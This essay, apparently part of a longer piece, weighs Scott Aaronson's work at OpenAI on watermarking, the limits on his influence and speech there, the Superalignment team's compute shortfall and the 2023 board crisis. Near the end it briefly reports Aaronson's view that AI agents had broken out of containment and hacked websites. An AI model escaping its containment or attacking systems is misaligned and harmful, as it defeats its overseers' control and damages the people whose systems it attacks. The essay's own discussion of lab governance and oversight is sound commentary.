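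But Christiano was recommending hands-on work with the newest models, which has a more awkward history than Aaronson's theorems. Richard Ngo, who worked on safety at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021, describes that history in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). Christiano, Leike and others had developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, as a step towards supervising more capable systems. It also made the models much more pleasant to use. OpenAI's raters preferred answers from a small model trained this way to those from a version of GPT-3 with more than 100 times as many parameters. Schulman defended another project, a model that could browse the web, by arguing that being able to look things up would make a model more honest. According to Ngo, that project became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT,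 which brought many billions of dollars into AI.

Christiano disputes part of this. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had just trained it on examples of good conversation. The comparison with GPT-3 may also overstate how good the small model was, since it had learned to please those particular raters. But even if Ngo is only partly right, anyone thinking of joining a frontier lab faces an uncomfortable trade-off, because safety research that improves how a model behaves can both protect people and help sell the model. Aaronson's work avoided this problem largely because it did not change the model itself.

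Aaronson may still have sped up AI indirectly, if having a trusted safety researcher made it easier for OpenAI to keep racing. In early 2023 his friends in the Bay Area asked how he could defend OpenAI's existence when it had teamed up with Microsoft and baited Google into a race. He replied that his job was to make OpenAI's products safer, and asked whether they would rather he didn't. They told him to carry on, and only wondered why he didn't seem sadder about it. Even people who thought OpenAI was endangering the world wanted him there, which counts in his favour, but his reply didn't answer their question about the company.

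In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson put the chance that the generative AI race would play a central causal role in human extinction at about 2%. He saw a similar or even higher chance that it would play a central role in saving humanity. On balance he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution". One reader, Shmi, asked what extreme caution would consist of.

Aaronson distinguished that estimate from his "Faust parameter" of 2%, the highest probability of existential catastrophe that he might accept in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. That is a startling number for a safety researcher to publish. With eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of killing everyone means 160 million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. Carlsmith's view that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone seems much easier to defend.

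Comparing the chance that AI causes extinction with the chance that it saves humanity doesn't support racing either. A few years' delay would postpone any rescue, and people might die in the meantime, but it probably wouldn't prevent the rescue and might make extinction less likely. To favour speed, Aaronson would need some further reason to think that delay would do serious harm or that researchers would waste the extra time.

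He came closest to arguing this in late March 2023, after more than a thousand people had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in scaling up AI models. In *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*, he said he was speaking only for himself. He asked the signatories whether their reasoning would also have stopped the printing press or the internet, why the pause should last six months, how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and whether they had been dismissing GPT as unimpressive until the week before.

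These are good questions for signatories who thought GPT was both useless and dangerous. But they barely weaken the case for a pause, as Aaronson more or less admitted by answering all four on Yudkowsky's behalf. His answers were that AI differs from the printing press because it could one day be to us what we are to orangutans; that six months is far too short but better than nothing; that scaling can resume once people understand their AIs well enough to explain mathematically why they will do no harm; and that GPT-4 is frightening because it is impressive. Aaronson's remaining objection was that he couldn't see why a story ending in everyone's death was a thousand times likelier than one in which AI saves the world. A commenter called Pat replied that it doesn't have to be, since even odds would be reason enough to stop.

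Aaronson said that a single major human tragedy caused by a generative AI model might change his mind. He also disclosed that some people inside OpenAI were arguing forcefully for slowing down, which was useful for outsiders to know. But waiting for a tragedy is an odd rule for someone whose first idea at OpenAI had been a theory of how to learn when one wrong query might kill you. The rule makes sense only if smaller disasters reliably come before the final one, which Aaronson thought likely but the people he was arguing with did not.

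None of this shows that his posts sped anything up. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had strong commercial reasons to keep going, and they probably wouldn't have gone noticeably slower without a sceptical essay on a computer scientist's blog. Ngo's more serious charge is about what safety researchers at these companies leave unsaid. People saw that Christiano was thoughtful and that his predictions were coming true, Ngo writes, and took this as a reason to trust OpenAI's strategy as a whole. Christiano did not correct them in public. Ngo is equally critical of himself. He once voted down a post criticising the community's silence about AI companies, probably because he feared it would alienate OpenAI.

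A commenter on Ngo's essay objected that people who stay away end up worse off and get no credit. The commenter's own research group decided in 2023 not to publish ideas that might have made models more capable, and then struggled to keep staff and find funding. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, has a large audience partly because he joined OpenAI before he left it and spoke out. This is a fair point about incentives, but it justifies joining a company only for people who later tell the public what they learned there.

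Aaronson eventually told the public about OpenAI's concerns over watermarking. In May 2024, while still at the company, he wrote of a fear that watermarking could put "any AI company that uses it" at a disadvantage. Only in 2026 did he write that the OpenAI leadership's main worry had been losing customers. Anyone deciding in 2023 how far to trust the company would have learned more from knowing about that worry than from knowing that he worked there.

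## How much independence and influence he had inside the company

Whether Aaronson could have told the public more, and sooner, depends partly on the terms of the non-disclosure agreement he mentioned in his first post. In comment 95, a reader called Max asked him to explain it. Max thought that restrictions on speech, especially about one's own work, take the fun out of science and hold it back, and he asked whether Aaronson would accept a university job on the same terms. Aaronson did not answer the university question in his reply, comment 131, but said the agreement covered OpenAI's intellectual property, such as features of its models that gave it a competitive edge. He said he didn't much care about those, and that OpenAI wanted him to share his research on complexity theory and safety.

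His answer held up as far as the research went. He explained the watermark to a public audience within five months of joining. In spring 2024 he gave a talk, *Circuit Conspiracies*, at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. It was about a class of open problem that comes up both in interpreting neural networks and in experiments meant to show quantum computers outperforming ordinary ones.

An agreement of this kind is more likely to restrict what someone can say when the subject is what the company does with the research. Outsiders most needed to know why OpenAI hadn't switched the watermark on, and part of the reason was commercial. Such agreements usually protect a company's view of its own competitive position. In May 2024 Aaronson mentioned the commercial risk only in general terms. A reader of his 2025 post *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More* asked what had become of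 the watermark. He replied that OpenAI had never deployed it, partly because it feared losing customers, and referred the reader to The Wall Street Journal, which had reported this in August 2024. It isn't clear whether the agreement or ordinary discretion had kept him from saying so before the newspaper did.

A contract forbidding criticism would have been a more serious restriction. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage the company. Anyone who refused stood to lose shares they had already earned, and anyone who signed couldn't admit that the agreement existed. A reader called anon85 therefore asked Aaronson to say that he was under no agreement whose existence he had to keep secret, because someone who had signed one would have to lie or keep quiet. Aaronson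 replied that, as far as he knew, he was under neither a non-disparagement agreement nor an NDA of that kind.

He still worked at OpenAI when he wrote this, and the company presented these agreements to people when they left. But the threat depended on equity, and as a temporary contractor he had none. OpenAI also dropped the practice within a week of Piper's report. Contractors can face the same demand elsewhere, and a reader called Aram had turned down a consulting agreement over it. Aaronson wrote that he never wanted to have to sign such an agreement, and his frankness in 2026 about the leadership's motives suggests that he didn't sign one.

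Aaronson didn't need the job at OpenAI. When a commenter remarked in 2022 that AI would give him something to fall back on if quantum computers failed, he replied, "I have tenure." If he had fallen out with OpenAI, he would have lost some interesting colleagues and returned early to his professorship. Employees with large shareholdings had far more to lose. One of Aaronson's readers, MaxM, thought the outcome was settled in advance because OpenAI had made people responsible for ethical limits that might cost them a fortune to enforce.

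The same terms gave Aaronson little leverage. He worked mostly from Texas, on a contract with an end date, and a threat to leave would not have worried anyone much. The World Science Festival's *Scott Aaronson* page calls him a "guest researcher", which seems about right.

### The Superalignment team

Any influence Aaronson had came largely through Leike and Sutskever. In July 2023 they became joint leaders of the new Superalignment team, which included Aaronson. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) set the team the goal of solving, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote to this work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

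That promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later quadrupled, the full amount would be only 5% of the new total. The team doesn't seem to have received even that. In Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, Jeremy Kahn (2024) cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that the leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests for processors and that its budget never came close to 20%.

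On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever, a board member, supported the dismissal. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Sutskever changed sides. Within five days Altman was back, with a mostly new board.

Aaronson concluded that a bad feeling among safety-minded people would never be enough to slow AI down. He thought it would take dramatic evidence, from real life or a controlled experiment, so he came to put more weight on research that looks for dangerous abilities in models. He may well be right, but the crisis is an imperfect test of his view, because the board's stated complaint was about Altman's candour and it never claimed to have found a dangerous model.

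Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI split up their team and moved its members into other groups. Sutskever said he was confident that the company would build safe and beneficial artificial general intelligence. Leike, by contrast, wrote on X that he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's priorities for quite some time, that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His account makes Kahn's anonymous sources easier to believe.

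Aaronson wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that Leike's resignation shocked him. Leike was one of his two bosses and said he had been arguing with the leadership for a long time. Perhaps only the timing surprised Aaronson, but it looks as though he saw little of the arguments that mattered most to his own team. He linked to Leike's statement without discussing its complaints. He also asked, as an open question, what fraction of its computing power a company should set aside for alignment, although OpenAI had already named a figure and Leike, who led the team, was saying that it had run short of computing power.

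The break-up did less harm to the watermark than one might expect, because most of the people who could get it deployed worked elsewhere in the company, and Aaronson admitted that the project had never been a great fit for Superalignment. A commenter, Devdatt, asked how it would reduce the chance of AI destroying humanity. Aaronson said it wouldn't, except as a test of whether AI companies could coordinate on a popular safety measure that might hurt any company that adopted it alone. That test is a better reason to care about watermarking than catching cheats. Aaronson planned to spend his remaining months at OpenAI pushing to get the watermark deployed, but he didn't succeed.

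### What he could see from there

In the same post, Aaronson wrote that the leaders and ordinary engineers he had met at OpenAI were all earnest and "dead serious" about getting AI right for humanity. He acknowledged that he had mostly dealt with people who cared about safety. John Schilling replied in comment 17 that if there were a room where insiders laughed at such people, they would have let Aaronson in only if he signed an agreement not to mention it or was a billion-dollar investor.

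Schilling was right that the missing room proves little. Suppose you thought there was a 50% chance that such a group existed, and a 5% chance that a part-time visitor would notice it if it did. Hearing that he noticed nothing should lower your estimate only to about 49%. Aaronson's evidence about the engineers is much better, because he spent two years talking to them.

In comment 20, Aaronson said he had been careful not to claim that the room couldn't exist. He thought the simplest explanation was that nearly everyone at OpenAI believed in building AI that benefits humanity, though to different extents and "with wildly different ways of operationalizing what it means". Michael Vassar, another commenter, replied that if clever people all profess the same belief but mean wildly different things by it, the simplest explanation is that they have agreed on a way of talking that presupposes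 bad faith. That goes too far, since people sincerely disagree about what justice or good parenting requires. But his argument does show that you can predict little about what a company will do from a shared mission statement.

Schilling then turned his suspicion to Altman. He doubted that Altman wanted to benefit anyone beyond a narrow group that included Altman himself, and thought the only question was how large the cynical inner circle was. He took the departures as a sign that anyone inside who was paying attention could see serious problems. Aaronson answered that he knew most of the people who had left and had talked to many of them afterwards. He said their views of the leadership's motives were probably closer to his own than to Schilling's. This was his strongest point in the exchange, because former staff have had a closer view than a visitor and have less reason to be loyal, though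 some of them may have signed the agreements that Piper described.

Leike's complaint could be true even if everyone at OpenAI was sincere, however. People who believe in the mission can still repeatedly put the next product ahead of the alignment team because customers are waiting and competitors are close. Aaronson acknowledged this risk when he wrote that outsiders could fairly ask "whether even good intentions can survive bad incentives", and he said he didn't know the answer. The team's shortage of computing power and the unused watermark were both evidence that bad incentives were outweighing good intentions at OpenAI.

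He also argued that anyone who takes AI catastrophe seriously should hold OpenAI to "ridiculously, world-historically high standards", while anyone who doesn't should judge it like other companies. He thought it did really well by the second standard, since other firms had kept selling cigarettes, asbestos and leaded petrol after they knew the dangers. But Aaronson had put the chance of the AI race playing a central role in human extinction at 2%, so he belongs in the first group, and a favourable comparison with those firms can't reassure him much.

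### Other arrangements

In 2022 a LessWrong commenter had preferred that Aaronson do this work at a university, and after leaving OpenAI he did. In 2025 he announced a large grant from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, to build a group of students and postdocs at UT Austin. They would work on some of the topics he had thought about at OpenAI, including cryptographic backdoors and interpreting neural networks. He also wanted the group to be a "consulting shop" where anyone working on alignment could bring a problem in theoretical computer science. He already had two doctoral students and several undergraduates, and some of them were working closely with Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

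Aaronson's topics in talks such as USC's *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment* include watermarking and guarantees for how a system will behave in situations unlike those it trained on. Stony Brook University's event of the same name covered similar topics. By October 2026 he had also announced a new course at UT Austin, "AI Alignment Theory".

He gave up little by moving this research. Sutskever and others had recruited him by arguing that in most of AI it is enough to try something and see it work, but in safety it matters a great deal what you can prove. Proofs don't require access to a company's unreleased models. Aaronson expects theory to matter less than experiment in alignment, and a researcher whose experiments need those models would lose much more than he would by staying at a university. OpenAI did provide an engineer to build the watermark prototype, which a university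 group might have managed only on a smaller model.

University researchers also depend on funders. Aaronson feared for his quantum computing grants because the National Science Foundation had just halved its graduate fellowships. A commenter called amon suggested that technology companies could pay for academic research through a charity, which would prevent them from influencing what scientists said the way tobacco companies once did. A private foundation such as Open Philanthropy doesn't sell a chatbot, but it still chooses which research to fund.

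Christiano took a different course in September 2026 by accepting formal authority. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI Group PBC, the company that builds and sells the models. He also became a non-voting observer on the company's board and joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which "provides governance over safety and security practices" throughout OpenAI, including the company. OpenAI (2024), in *An update on our safety & security practices*, had given the committee, along with the full board, authority to delay a model's release until the company addresses safety concerns, and Aaronson never had comparable power.

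OpenAI has gained a well-informed overseer in Christiano, but the US government will lose his help with testing models. He remains a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body where he has worked on testing frontier models. He will now recuse himself there from everything to do with OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

The crisis of 2023 also shows how a board's authority can fail. The directors used their power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't keep the company going without its staff. A delayed release is much easier for employees to accept than the loss of their chief executive, so the committee should find its power easier to use. The committee may also have outside support, since OpenAI made commitments about its governance in connection with reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware before its reorganisation in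 October 2025.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models from outside the company.

METR's review is much more useful to an outsider than Aaronson's testimony in 2024. He could report that the staff were sincere, whereas METR examined a specific claim about risk and said publicly where the support for it was weak. But reviewers like METR depend on the company for access and can't stop a release.

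Some mathematicians now advise OpenAI without joining it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that on October 6, 2026, the company released 372 mathematical results from its models, on the recommendation of an advisory group that includes Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. So OpenAI takes advice from prominent academics, at least on how to publish mathematics, where following it is unlikely to drive away many customers.

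### Aaronson in late 2026

By May 2024 Aaronson had written that mostly avoiding the subject of AI risk for 15 years "now seems like a huge mistake". He was blunter in September 2026, writing in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilisation in our lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong.

He argued that he had only kept a promise. Twenty years earlier, he and other sceptical computer scientists would have said that there would be plenty of warning before AI took over the world. AI agents would break out of containment and hack websites, AI would solve famous mathematical problems, and that would be the time to panic. Both had now happened. He thought the Singularity had already begun, though he had once considered this runaway growth of machine intelligence far off. He no longer expected to prove a theorem because anyone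 needed him to. He was conceding that Yudkowsky had picked the right problem, but he didn't adopt Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom, and wrote that there was still enormous uncertainty about the outcome.

The 372 mathematical results OpenAI released in October included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving it for as long as he had known her. A group called the Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI for the release. In an update on October 9, Aaronson rejected the idea that companies should leave unsolved problems to mathematicians. He thought such a restriction served mathematicians' careers more than the public, went against the principle that anyone may try to solve a problem, and was impossible to enforce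 once ordinary subscribers had similar tools.

But he also wrote that mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists should "absolutely" press AI companies to behave better, partly on matters within their own fields and, "much more consequentially", on the pace of AI progress, alignment and preventing a catastrophe. In March 2023 he had responded to the call for a six-month pause with a list of sceptical questions. He had concluded from the board crisis that only dramatic evidence would slow AI down, and his new position fits that conclusion because he now believed such evidence had arrived. He was glad that academics were increasingly applying this pressure, and hoped he had played "a tiny part". His account of why OpenAI held back the watermark is probably the best example of that part.
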